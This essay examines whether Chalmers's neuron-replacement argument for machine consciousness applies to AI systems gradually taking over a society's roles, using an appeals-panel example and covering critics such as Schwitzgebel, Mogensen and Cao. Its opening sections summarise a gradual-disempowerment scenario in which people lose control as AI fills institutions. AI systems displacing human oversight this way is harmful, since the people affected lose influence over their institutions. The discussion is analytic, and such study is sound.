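# Does the neuron-replacement argument carry over to handing a civilization's roles to AI?

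## The analogy between replacing neurons and replacing people

Neuron replacement is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A surgeon replaces the cells of a living brain, one by one, with electronic chips that do exactly the same work, until no cells remain. Philosophers use the story to ask what would happen to the person's conscious experience. David Chalmers gives the best-known version in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), where he argues that experience would continue unchanged. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.

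The same story appears in writing about artificial intelligence and society. If AI systems take over a society's jobs and offices one at a time, the society resembles the brain in that story, with people in place of neurons. For the analogy to show that whatever was valuable about the society would also survive, AI systems must relate to the people they replace roughly as the chips relate to the neurons, and it is far from obvious that they do.

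### Replacing a brain cell by cell

Chalmers begins by replacing a single neuron with a silicon chip. Tiny transducers, devices that convert one kind of signal into another, pick up the electrical signals and chemical ions that used to reach the neuron. The chip computes how the neuron would have responded, and transducers convert the result back into electrical and chemical form, so the neighboring cells receive the same inputs as before. When an adjacent neuron is replaced too, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly and need no transducers between them. The silicon region grows this way, with biochemical mechanisms only at its edge, until it has replaced every neuron. Chalmers lists Zenon Pylyshyn and Steven Savitt (both in 1980), Tom Cuda (1985) and John Searle (1992) among those who had already discussed the idea. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a version even earlier,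 in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). In his version, the surgeon, probably a machine, works through the brain in clumps of about 100 neurons. The patient stays awake and holds a button that switches between each clump and a computer simulation of it. If pressing the button makes no difference, the surgeon removes the clump.

Searle and Chalmers draw opposite conclusions from neuron replacement. Searle imagined a patient who goes blind as silicon replaces his neurons, and who hears his own voice, out of his control, calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that a brain whose processing has not changed has no room for the patient's silent horror, and that a rational being could not plausibly be wrong about nearly everything it experiences. He calls this a plausibility argument and says it is not conclusive. Searle had also mentioned that silicon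 might leave the patient paralyzed, and Chalmers answers that if the chips fail to duplicate the brain's organization, his principle "does not even come into play."

### What has to stay the same

The organization in question is functional organization: the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, leaving out the material of the parts. To specify one, Chalmers says, you need a number of components, a set of possible states for each component, and the rules by which states depend on one another. The rules cover how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on whatever comes in from outside, and how the system's outputs depend on the components' earlier states. For a system with n components one can write this as

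sᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t)) and y(t+1) = g(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t)),

where sᵢ is the state of component i, x is the input and y is the output. If two systems have matching components and states, and the same functions f and g, they have the same functional organization. It makes no difference whether the states are voltages or chemical concentrations.

The states of a system's components could also be votes. For example, a panel of three officials might decide appeals from people whom a ministry has turned down for a benefit. The appellant, say a man with a back injury who has lost his disability payments, sends in a form and a doctor's letter and then answers questions at a hearing. The officials discuss the case and vote to allow or dismiss the appeal, and the majority decides. The panel writes to the appellant with its reasons. Every few months it reports to the minister, who appoints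 the officials and answers to parliament for the benefits system. In Chalmers's terms, the officials are components with two possible states at the moment of voting, and each vote depends on the file, the hearing and what the other two officials have said. There are eight possible patterns of votes, four of which allow the appeal.

How much of this belongs in the description depends on grain, which is how finely one divides a system into parts and states when describing its organization. Suppose there is a second panel on which the chair alone decides and the other two officials just sign. The two panels' rules give the same result for six of the eight voting patterns and differ on the two where the chair stands alone against both colleagues. If the chair never happens to stand alone, the panels could publish matching decisions for years, and an observer who saw only the appeals and decisions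 would think they were organized the same way. Their organizations would still differ, because the rules also cover voting patterns that never occur.

Chalmers describes the brain at a level of detail fine enough to determine everything it is able and inclined to do. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, though a coarser one might be too. Describing the brain as two interacting hemispheres also captures its functional organization, but very crudely. The right level is less obvious for a society, which could be described ministry by ministry, person by person, or down to the habits each person has when reading a doctor's letter.

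A role is a position with its inputs, powers and duties, and its occupant is the person or AI that fills it. Philosophers of mind make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes functionalism as the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, regardless of whether neurons, transistors or something else plays that role.

But a role in an office specifies less than a role in a brain. A page of regulations can describe an official's role on the panel: read the file, attend the hearing, vote, give reasons. A neuron's role is everything it does to the cells around it, so a chip that fills the role has to do all of that. A new official can fill a seat on the panel and do the job quite differently from the last one, perhaps trusting doctors' letters more or giving way less easily to the chair. The panel then works differently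 in detail, even though the official's role hasn't changed. So if we describe a society in enough detail, ordinary retirement already breaks the condition on which the neuron argument rests, yet few people would conclude that a society stops being itself whenever an official retires. Anyone who wants to apply the argument to a society has to choose a level of detail coarse enough that human turnover meets the condition, and then check whether replacement by AI meets it too.

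### Handing the roles over

In a handover, AI systems come to fill most of the roles that steer a society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how this could happen without any AI seizing power. In their scenario, machines become more competitive than people at almost everything a society needs, including paid work, decision-making, art and companionship. Organizations that keep people in charge lose ground to those that do not. The researchers trace this through the economy, culture and the state, and expect the pressure in each to spread to the others. They fear that people will end up with no real influence over any of the three, in part because institutions that can do without people's work have less reason to serve people.

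Replacement on the appeals panel might start with software that summarizes files. Later, an AI system takes a retired official's seat, then another seat, then the chair. The minister comes to rely on another system to summarize the panel's reports. The process resembles the surgery in that each step looks small.

The surgeon installs a chip because it matches the neuron, whereas in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, an employer installs an AI system because it is cheaper, faster or better than the person. The ministry would have no reason to replace the official with an AI that matched the official in every respect, including cost. A cheaper system could still, in principle, decide every case as the official would have, but nobody in the process is paid to check that it does. In Moravec's operating theater, checking for sameness is most of what the patient and the surgeon do.

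### Who has compared the two

Philosophers of mind have long compared crowds of people to brains, but in their cases people replace neurons rather than being replaced themselves. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, recalls a 1978 case of Ned Block's in which a large assembly of people with walkie-talkies reproduces the organization of a mind. Chalmers reaches such cases gradually, by replacing neurons one at a time with tiny people, or with people of normal size who sit outside the skull and have radio links to the body. The people do precisely what the neurons did, and the puzzle is whether the crowd as a whole is conscious.

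In *The Ship of Theseus of the State*, Max Ramsahoye applies the replacement sequence directly to a society. He combines Plato's ship of state, which needs a wise pilot, with the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced as they rotted until none of the original wood was left. Philosophers argued about whether it was still the same ship. Ramsahoye quotes Chalmers's sequence at length, from the first neuron to the last, and then pictures civilization as a network of intelligent agents that is gradually exchanging its human members for "functionally interchangeable (and even more efficient)" AI agents. He asks whether it remains the same vessel.

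He says no, although the sequence he quotes was leading toward yes. AI agents process faster, remember more and run around the clock, so the vessel is now traveling at "Warp Speed," and he thinks humans will lose control sooner or later. He leaves open whether the AI agents that take over will look after human welfare, morality and culture.

The answer is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the quotation. A chip that fired a thousand times faster than its neuron would not have "the right input/output function," which is the only thing Chalmers requires of it. Similarly, if AI agents differ from people as much as Ramsahoye says, the two are not functionally interchangeable in the sense the neuron argument requires. He keeps the idea of gradual replacement but drops the same-organization premise, that each replacement leaves the functional organization of the whole unchanged. He is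 more convincing on why societies have stayed recognizable for so long despite human turnover. Class immobility, durable institutions and mass socialization fit each generation into the places of the one before, and he thinks AI agents threaten that continuity.

Moravec looks like another candidate because his work contains both halves of the comparison. In *Mind Children* (1988), he foresees a "postbiological" world in which intelligent machines carry on human culture without human beings or their genes. The same book also describes the brain surgery, according to *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's (1989) review in The New Yorker. The surgeon now works down through the brain layer by layer instead of clump by clump.

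Moravec's *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, shows most clearly how the halves fit together. He expects machines to surpass us, and he finds it disappointing to think of spending a long life listening to them explain their discoveries in baby talk. The surgery is a way for an individual to keep up. The 1978 essay has the same structure but is blunter. It predicts that the ratio of people to machines will approach zero and that a descendant of our culture, though not of our genes, will inherit the universe. It then offers the surgery as another possibility "for the egomaniacs among us." The transfer is therefore an alternative to being succeeded, and neither essay treats the succession itself as an operation on society that leaves society's organization intact. The patient's organization does not stay fixed for long either. As soon as the transfer is complete, the patient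 turns a dial from "slow" to "fast" and, in the later version, starts by editing out boredom.

Leithauser also quotes a slower method from *Mind Children* that resembles a handover more than the surgery does. A computer taps the corpus callosum, the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres, and models the signals passing through it. It then begins to insert its own messages, which bring new knowledge and skills, and takes over lost functions as the brain fades with age. An AI assistant to the appeals panel could progress in a similar way, from reading the files to drafting the reasons to casting the votes. But a device that adds knowledge and skills changes the organization, and Chalmers's argument doesn't cover such changes. Leithauser also noticed that in Moravec's future, individuals become immortal but the human species disappears.

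Some people still treat copying oneself as a substitute for having heirs, though Moravec had at least kept the two apart. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026), which first appeared in The Guardian in May, opens with a dinner party for AI workers in Silicon Valley. By one guest's paraphrase, the host marveled that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their consciousnesses instead. This is a secondhand account of a casual remark.

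The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that future AIs are literally our descendants, and he welcomes them as heirs for reasons unrelated to neurons. He takes the phrase "mind children" from Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us code for behavior, and holds that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been in culture rather than DNA. In his view, we are now giving AIs our humor, friendship, law and democracy, and they will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help build.

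Hanson's blog post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defends "descendant" as a technical term of Darwinian theory. He accepts that the term covers even a pebble knocked along by another pebble, though he doesn't consider that pebble a descendant worth much. One reader objected that stretching the word gives nobody a reason to care about AI descendants. This seems right, since a word that also covers pebbles can't supply that reason, which must instead come from which features AIs inherit and how much those features matter. Hanson's case doesn't require AI systems to do what people did in the same way. He expects them to be strange and thinks we should favor them regardless, so his case would gain little if the neuron analogy succeeded and would be no weaker if it failed.

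### The question for the appeals panel

Suppose AI systems fill all three seats on the panel. On paper, only the members have changed. The man with the back injury still gets a hearing and a letter with reasons, two votes out of three still settle his case, and the minister still gets a report.

Reasoning like Chalmers's might carry over, for at least some of the things people want to keep, if the panel and the society around it still have the same functional organization at a level of detail that includes what the appellant and the minister were relying on. Otherwise the argument no longer applies, and anything worth keeping will need some other protection.

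## Setting out the neuron argument and its conditions

Many people who study machine consciousness still find the gradual-replacement argument persuasive. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey of experts, 66 participants estimated how likely it is that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience. The median answer was 90%, and the most common was 100%. One reason participants gave was that someone could gradually transform a conscious biological system into a digital one.

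Chalmers uses gradual replacement to defend a principle he calls organizational invariance: if two systems have the same fine-grained functional organization, they have the same conscious experiences. He uses Fading Qualia to argue that a brain made of chips would have experience at all, and Dancing Qualia to argue that the experience would be of the same kind. In both, he assumes the principle is false and derives a consequence that is hard to believe. The principle concerns what can happen under the actual laws of nature. He accepts that one can coherently imagine an unconscious duplicate of a person, but this doesn't refute the principle, just as being able to imagine a world without relativity doesn't refute Einstein.

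### Fading Qualia

The argument has seven steps.

1. Suppose the principle is false. Then a conscious person could have a functional isomorph with no experience at all. (A functional isomorph is a system with the same functional organization, in corresponding states. A sleeping twin doesn't count.) Chalmers calls this isomorph Robot and makes it out of silicon chips.
2. Between the person and Robot lies a series of systems. Each has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the system before it, and all of them have the same functional organization.
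3. The person has rich experience and Robot has none, so somewhere along the series experience either vanishes all at once or fades by degrees.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish all at once, because a single neuron would then make the difference between rich experience and nothing.
5. If it fades by degrees, some system in the middle has faint experiences and is convinced that they are vivid. Chalmers calls this system Joe. Joe is conscious and rational, and he is wrong about everything he is experiencing.
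6. It is very unlikely that a being like Joe could exist.
7. So the supposition is probably false, and Robot is conscious.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents a simpler, inductive version of the argument as a challenge to non-physicalist theories of mind. In this version, replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so experience stays the same, and the step can be repeated until no neurons are left. Chalmers doesn't argue this way, since the same reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap. He allows that experience might fade a little at each step, then uses the case of Joe to argue against this.

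Every system in the series must have the same organization, and the surgeon can connect neighboring chips directly without changing it. Suppose neuron A used to excite neuron B. In a description of the brain's organization, this means that B's next state depends in a certain way on A's present state. When chips replace both neurons but the transducers remain, one transducer turns chip A's result into chemicals, and another turns the chemicals back into a digital signal for chip B. A wire that carries the result directly, with the same delay, preserves B's dependence on A, and it preserves the whole organization as long as the chemicals had no other effect. If some of them also drifted to a third cell, that cell depended on A too, and the wire removes a dependency that belongs in the description.

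Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with shouting fans, red and yellow uniforms, the smell of junk food and a throbbing headache. If experience could vanish all at once, switching back and forth between one neuron and its replacement chip could make the whole scene blink on and off for him. Replacing parts within that neuron could even narrow the difference to a few molecules. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law that jumps like this. In some systems a tiny cause does have a huge effect, but the effect still passes through the values in between, so experience would fade rather than vanish all at once.

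Sebastián and Martínez challenged this in 2024 with an equation that Mogensen discusses. They let H stand for how vivid a person's experience is and L for the number of active neurons:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

Vividness is steady when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at H = 0 or H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2. When L is above −1/4, the solution with the plus sign is stable, and vividness can stay at about 0.7 or more. Just below −1/4, that solution disappears and H drops toward zero, so losing one more neuron could end vivid experience. Mogensen objects that H still passes through every value on its way down, and that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness follows this equation.

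That leaves Joe, about halfway along the series. Where the original person sees bright red, Joe sees a tepid pink. The roar of the crowd is a distant rumble to him, and the headache is a twinge. But he functions exactly as the original person does, so he exclaims about the bright uniforms and may complain about the noise. If what he believes depends on how he functions, he believes all of it too. Chalmers doesn't say that nobody could be so wrong. Some people who have gone blind sincerely insist that they can see, but he puts this down to damage in the way they form beliefs. Joe has no such damage. He talks sensibly and reasons well, and in every familiar case a person like that can judge roughly what he or she is experiencing. (When people doze off, their experience fades as well, but so does their functioning.)

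Ned Block disputes that Joe is undamaged. According to Mogensen, Block thinks it natural to call Joe's condition a malfunction, because the processes by which Joe examines his own experience are misfiring completely. Chalmers can answer that Joe functions just as a healthy person does, but this assumes that functional organization determines whether someone is healthy, which is close to the point in dispute. Mogensen agrees that this is a weakness in the argument, though he wouldn't be surprised if someone managed to fix it.

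Unlike Joe, Searle's blind patient knows he is blind but can't say so. Chalmers thinks the brain has nowhere to hold this knowledge. The remaining neurons still support the ordinary beliefs of someone watching a game, as they always did. Searle surely doesn't think the chips have the new beliefs. So the patient's thought would have to change from "Nice basketball game" to "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" with nothing in the brain to account for it.

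The principle applies only if the chips work the same way as the neurons they replace, so a failed operation that left the patient paralyzed would not be evidence against it. It also doesn't cover chips that work differently from the neurons, even if they work better.

### Dancing Qualia

Robot might be conscious and still see blue where a person sees red. The Fading Qualia argument can't rule this out, so Chalmers needs another argument. A series of systems could see colors intermediate between red and blue, and none of them would be badly wrong about anything, since each would still see differences where it claimed to see them.

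1. Suppose two functional isomorphs can have different experiences. Looking at the same apple, a person sees red and a silicon isomorph sees blue.
2. Build the series between them again, and look at the systems with 10% of the brain replaced, 20%, and so on. Red can't turn into blue in ten steps that are all too small to notice, so at least two neighbors on this list have noticeably different experiences.
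3. For simplicity, let one of these neighbors be the original person and call the other Bill. Bill has silicon in one small region where the person has neurons, and he sees blue.
4. Install a silicon circuit like Bill's in the person's head as a backup. Add a switch that determines which circuit, the neural one or the silicon one, acts on the rest of the brain.
5. Flip the switch. The person is now just like Bill, apart from an idle piece of neural tissue, and so sees blue. Flip it back and the apple is red again.
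6. The person's functional organization is the same as it would have been without the flip. So the person notices nothing, even while staring at the apple as the colors "dance."
7. It is extremely unlikely that a rational person who was paying attention could miss this. So the supposition is probably false.

The backup circuit has to be in the right state when it takes over, or the switch itself would change the organization. Chalmers suggests leaving both circuits' inputs connected throughout, so that their states continue to correspond, and switching only the outputs.

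He limits the silicon to a tenth of the brain because he worries about personal identity. If the switch replaced half the brain, one might say it had created a new person, who wouldn't be expected to notice a change. He thinks 20% or 25% might still be safe. But whatever the size of the step, a very slight difference could go unnoticed, such as between two neighboring shades of dark red. One could also claim that colors flip only at the edge of vision, where nobody is attending to them. Chalmers concedes that his argument excludes neither possibility, but he finds both arbitrary.

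He also points out that a brain's molecules are always moving and its atoms being replaced while its cells go on doing the same work. If experience depended on such details, the colors we experience might be dancing all the time without our noticing. We doubt this because we assume we would notice, but anyone who accepts Dancing Qualia has given up that assumption.

The subject would report a constant shade of red, and we can know this without performing the experiment. Chalmers thinks that performing it would make his conclusion hard to dispute. I expect it would mainly convince people who already trusted such reports, for a reason Schwitzgebel has developed.

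### Speed and history

Chalmers grants that Dancing Qualia leaves two further loopholes, one of which concerns speed. The equations that specify an organization describe it in steps, without specifying how long a step takes. If every part of a brain ran at half speed, and signals from the world also arrived at half speed, the same equations would describe it. But a full-speed brain wouldn't work normally with a half-speed circuit installed, so the experiment can't compare the two by switching between them. Chalmers proposes slowing down or speeding up the whole system until the circuits match, then running the experiment. This leaves open whether the change of speed could itself alter experience. He thinks it would be quite arbitrary if speed could invert colors when nothing else could.

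The remedy works only when all the parts change speed together. If one circuit in an otherwise normal brain runs twice as fast, its neighbors receive signals at the wrong times, and their next states differ. This changes the brain's organization, so the principle doesn't cover the case.

The other loophole is that two physically identical people might have different experiences because of their histories. For example, a person born in the Southern Hemisphere might see green where a physically identical twin born in the North sees red. Dancing Qualia doesn't address this possibility, because switching between circuits can't change where someone was born. Chalmers accepts that the past affects experience by shaping the brain, but the loophole requires the past to affect experience without leaving any trace in the brain, and he sees little reason to believe that.

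### Whether Joe's reports count as evidence

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, says the argument is meant for people who suspect that Robot's reports of vivid experiences are empty, since anyone who already believes those reports doesn't need it. To be persuaded, these people must find it absurd that Joe's reports could be wrong, even though Joe has the same organization as Robot and produces the same words by the same steps. Schwitzgebel, who has raised a similar objection with David Udell, doesn't see why they should find this absurd.

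He numbers the systems from 0, the original person, to N, Robot. His reader trusts system 0 and doubts system N. It would be odd to trust system N−1, which differs from Robot by a single neuron. The doubts may no longer apply somewhere further back, but the reader cannot work out where from the argument. The reader could extend trust forward from the person or doubt back from Robot, and has no reason from the series to prefer either.

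A simplified picture of introspection shows how Joe could be mistaken. Suppose a module in the brain sends a query to the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, to check whether an experience of red is occurring there. The surgeon has replaced that lobe with chips designed to return exactly the signals the neurons would have returned, so the module gets a yes whether or not there is any experience of red. Schwitzgebel doubts that introspection is this neat, but any process that relies on signals from the replaced region will have the same problem. The problem also applies to the person with the switch in Dancing Qualia.

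Chalmers has grounds for treating Joe and Robot differently. If Robot has no experience, then in a sense nobody is there to be wrong, whereas Joe is conscious, and conscious beings in good working order are usually right about their experience. But all the conscious beings behind that generalization had brains made entirely of neurons, and the doubter is asking whether it extends to someone with a silicon lobe. This objection makes Joe much less absurd to the people Chalmers most needs to convince, though it doesn't show that Joe could exist.

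Schwitzgebel himself is open to conscious beings made of other materials. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), he argues that the observable universe alone has about a trillion galaxies, so humans would be suspiciously lucky if only creatures with our detailed biology were conscious. This "Copernican" argument doesn't depend on copying a system's organization. It also supports a weaker conclusion, since he accepts that every conscious species might share some feature that silicon chips lack.

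### Borderline cases

Mogensen looks for an alternative to consciousness either vanishing suddenly or fading gradually. He begins with the view that conscious experience just is a certain pattern of activity in brain tissue, much as water is liquid H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear whether the object with that pattern is a brain. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze, though it remains a statue of Aristotle throughout.

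Joe's experience could go the same way. At first he definitely has the original, vivid experience of the game. Later it is indeterminate whether he has that experience or none. In the end he definitely has none. He never definitely has a faint experience that he mistakes for a vivid one, so he isn't the absurd figure in Chalmers's argument. There is also no particular neuron whose replacement definitely ends the experience. If Xᵢ is the i-th system in the series and E is the original experience, then "Xᵢ has E and Xᵢ₊₁ does not" isn't true for any i, because at the crucial stages neither half of the sentence is definitely true.

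Some philosophers think that even vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On their view, one neuron does make the difference, and Mogensen offers another comparison to make this easier to accept. Someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over in pencil, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the last legible copy still describes socks as bright as the first one did, and after that there is no sentence at all. Experience might likewise keep its full content until whatever carries that content fails.

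The difficulty comes when the surgeon doesn't pick neurons at random. Suppose chips replace all the neurons that encode vision and no others. On a biological view, the patient would presumably still hear and feel but see nothing, without noticing, which raises the same problem as Joe's case. Mogensen can avoid this only if the parts of the brain's activity are conscious solely as parts of one brain-wide pattern. Replacing the visual neurons would then put the patient's whole experience in question, not just sight. In an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen wrote that he goes "back and forth" on whether to believe this, although he is confident that consciousness has vague boundaries. He also wrote that he had "certainly not refuted" the argument.

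On a rival view, visual experience arises locally at the back of the brain. If so, Mogensen can't appeal to a brain-wide pattern, but Chalmers has a problem too, because a healthy person could have visual experiences that the regions responsible for introspection never detect. Mogensen's response is most useful to people who already think that consciousness requires living tissue. It lets them keep that view without accepting either the Joe case or a sudden jump, but it gives others little reason to adopt it.

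### A change that nobody experiences

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, accept that it would be absurd for someone to experience dancing colors and report nothing, but they deny that anyone in the story experiences them. In their view, Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change.

The patient, Bob, has a silicon copy of his visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what he sees. With the original cortex connected, the whole system is CarboBob, who sees a red apple. With the copy connected, it is SiliBob, who sees a blue one. For SiliBob to experience a change, he would have to remember the apple as red. But people probably recall how something looked by reactivating some of the same machinery that produced the experience. SiliBob's machinery is silicon, so he remembers the apple as having always been blue.

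Van Heuveln and his co-authors change the story so that readers aren't tempted to picture a little observer in the rest of the brain watching the colors change. Each flip of the switch now destroys the entire brain and instantly creates a copy in the other material. The new brain is exactly as it would be if the old one had never existed, so nothing in it could register that the apple used to look different.

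Chalmers's limit of a tenth doesn't answer the point about memory if the replaced tenth includes whatever reconstructs remembered colors. For SiliBob's memory of the color to depend on other regions, those regions would have to store the redness itself, and it is unclear how they could. This objection doesn't affect Fading Qualia, because Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now and doesn't have to remember anything. Chalmers originally considered Dancing Qualia the stronger argument, but by 2010, according to Mogensen, he thought Fading Qualia was stronger. Van Heuveln and colleagues take no position on whether the principle itself is true.

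### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

All these objections apply even if the chips work, but Rosa Cao doubts that they could. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), she argues that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of, and that neurons have to do far more than fire or stay silent. Schwitzgebel summarizes some of her examples. The length of a neuron's fibers affects when its signals arrive, and small differences in timing can have large consequences. A cell membrane contains tens of thousands of channels that respond to different chemicals in different ways. Nitric oxide passes straight through cell membranes and acts on structures inside, so it isn't confined to the connections between cells. Blood flow and supporting cells called glia also affect neurons. Many changes build up inside a cell over time without making it fire right away.

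A chip would have to reproduce all of this. Cao suggests counting a neuron's internal changes among its outputs, because they alter how it will respond later. Simulating these processes would also be difficult for a chip, because simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a great deal of computing power. Schwitzgebel concludes that probably only another neuron could do a neuron's job precisely enough.

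As Cao notes, none of this contradicts organizational invariance. The principle covers systems that have the same organization, and she doubts that a silicon system could ever be one of them. Chalmers had already considered that silicon might be unable to duplicate a neuron's function, and he replied that silicon systems would then be irrelevant to the principle. That is a fair defense, but if Cao is right, the principle could be true and still never apply to a brain made of chips.

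Her doubts are about the brain as a whole. She is agnostic or even optimistic about other materials supporting a very specific ability under restricted conditions, because many fewer properties matter. So the more of something's function we need to keep, the harder it is to replace.

### Conditions for a transfer

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) reaches a conditional conclusion much like Chalmers's: if consciousness depends on a system's internal causal organization, then an artificial system with this organization is conscious too. A critic has to name something that the artificial system lacks and explain why it matters. But the paper doesn't claim to show that consciousness depends on organization, and it excludes recordings and systems that match a brain only in their inputs and outputs. A device that replayed every state of a brain during a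 basketball game would go through the right sequence, but the sequence would stay the same even if someone turned off the lights in the arena.

For the neuron argument to support any transfer, from a brain or from anything else, five conditions have to hold.

1. The property at stake is an organizational invariant, meaning that a system keeps it through every change that preserves the system's pattern of causal interaction. Chalmers's two arguments are attempts to show this for conscious experience. They work by appealing to what a conscious person would notice, so they don't show it for other properties.

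2. Each new part keeps the local function of the old one, including in states that rarely occur. A good record isn't enough, as the example of the two appeals panels illustrates. The function also includes any internal changes that affect how the part responds later, so a replacement that gives the right answer today but learns differently from it fails this condition.

3. The links are preserved. Each part still depends on the same other parts, in the same way. A shortcut like the wire between two chips is fine if it carries everything that the old route carried. Even merging the work can be fine. In Chalmers's version with tiny people in place of neurons, the people gradually double up on their tasks until one of them does everything. That one has to keep a written record of the state of each original component, and the records have to affect one another just as the components did.

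4. Relative speeds are preserved, both among the parts and between the system and its surroundings. Slowing everything down together leaves the organization intact, though Chalmers's speed loophole then applies. Speeding up one part while the others stay the same changes how they interact.

5. The subject's judgment is unimpaired. Chalmers relies on this when he sets aside people who deny their own blindness, and Block questions whether Joe meets it. In the thought experiment, a person who was rational at the start remains rational in Chalmers's sense, because nothing about the person's functioning changes. In a transfer that does alter the organization, the subject's standards and powers of noticing may change along with everything else, and a report that nothing has been lost is then weak evidence.

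## Deciding what the handover is supposed to preserve

In a handover that met the surgeon's standard, AI systems would take over every role in a society. Each would respond as the person before it would have, depend on the same colleagues in the same way, and work at the same pace. A real handover probably wouldn't go this well. But even after this one, people could reasonably ask which of the things they cared about were still there, and knowing that the organization was intact would answer that question for only some of those things.

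### Properties that depend only on organization

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, gives a test for this. He asks whether a property is an organizational invariant, one that survives every change that preserves the organization. If P is such a property, and two systems S and S′ have the same organization, then

P(S) if and only if P(S′).

Chalmers allows five kinds of change to a system. You can move it, or stretch and squash it. You can replace small parts with others that do the same local job, as the surgeon does. You can also replace the links between parts, such as swapping a mechanical link in a telephone exchange for an electrical one, so long as each part still depends on the same others. The fifth kind is any other change that keeps the pattern of interaction between the parts the same. If any of these changes can remove a property, the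 property isn't an organizational invariant.

Most properties of a system can be lost even if its causal organization is preserved. An airplane stops flying if you move it to the ground, even if its parts go on interacting as before. A tube of toothpaste stops being one if somebody molds it into a ball or swaps the toothpaste for peanut butter. Digestion is the most instructive example because Chalmers uses the same procedure as in the neuron-replacement argument, gradually replacing the parts involved with pieces of metal while preserving every causal pattern. Eventually the system no longer breaks down food or extracts energy from it, because digestion needs a particular chemistry, which a description of the organization leaves out.

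Chalmers argues that most mental properties pass. In his view, a state is a belief, or a process is learning, because of the part it plays among other states, so any system with the same organization has it too. He doesn't think this is true of conscious experience, so he uses the Dancing Qualia argument to argue that experience also passes. He makes an exception for properties that depend partly on the surroundings. If you know that it's raining and someone carries you to a place where it's dry, you no longer know that it's raining, even if nothing in your brain has changed. History can matter in the same way. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that a newly created, cell-for-cell duplicate of you would not remember your bar mitzvah, because the duplicate never had one.

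The test for anything a civilization might want to keep is whether it depends on something besides the pattern, such as what the occupants of the roles are or what has happened to them.

### Output

People who care about what a society produces have the least to fear from a perfect isomorph. An appeals panel with three AI members would allow the appeal of the man with the back injury whenever the human panel would have, and his disability payments would start again. But as the digestion example suggests, the handover must leave the society's physical inputs and outputs alone and change only what happens in between. If electronic signals replaced a bakery's flour and loaves, the bakery could keep the same organization, but nobody could eat what it produced. Chalmers's chips likewise need transducers wherever they meet living neurons.

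A system can also keep its output after losing its organization. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* describes a version of Block's case in which a computer takes over a person's body and runs it from a huge set of spreadsheets. Each row lists a possible state of the body's senses, the movement to make in response, and the number of the sheet to open next. The computer only looks things up, but the spreadsheets are so thorough that the body behaves exactly as it would have with its brain. Someone who wants only correct decisions from the appeals panel can therefore do without the neuron argument. They need evidence that the panel will decide correctly, including in unusual cases, and how it reaches its decisions doesn't matter to them.

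### The society as an agent

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, counts corporations, courts and even states as agents. By his definition, an agent has beliefs about how things are, desires about how they should be, and the capacity to act on those desires in line with its beliefs. The appeals panel roughly fits. It forms a view of whether a claimant can work, aims to apply the benefit rules, and acts by allowing or dismissing appeals. List also thinks a group agent can have something like sleep. Over the vacation, his university shuts its offices, sets its email to automatic replies, and responds only to a real emergency, such as a scandal in the press.

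Beliefs and desires of this kind are defined by their function, so an isomorph with AI occupants would keep them, apart from any that depend on history or surroundings. List suggests, however, that an agent must be capable of conscious experience to matter morally in its own right, and that groups matter only through the individuals they affect. A company with AI in every job could survive as an agent and pursue market share for centuries, but on List's view its survival would be good only if it benefited someone.

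### Whether the society is conscious

If a society had experiences of its own, the neuron argument might at least protect those. In his best-known case, Block imagines a body that looks human but has radio links in place of a brain. For an hour, each of a billion people in China carries a two-way radio and does one simple job. One citizen might wait until satellites overhead display the letter G and a certain signal arrives from the body, then send a certain signal back and change the letter to M. Together the citizens have the functional organization of your brain, because during that hour they would respond as you would to any input. Block thinks there is good reason to doubt that this system feels anything.

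Chalmers replies that it seems just as unlikely that a mass of neurons should feel anything, yet brains do. He also uses his thought experiment, in which tiny people gradually replace neurons, to argue that such a system would be conscious even after a single person had taken over all the work. He adds that we shouldn't expect that person to have the system's experiences, because the person is "merely acting as a sort of causal facilitator."

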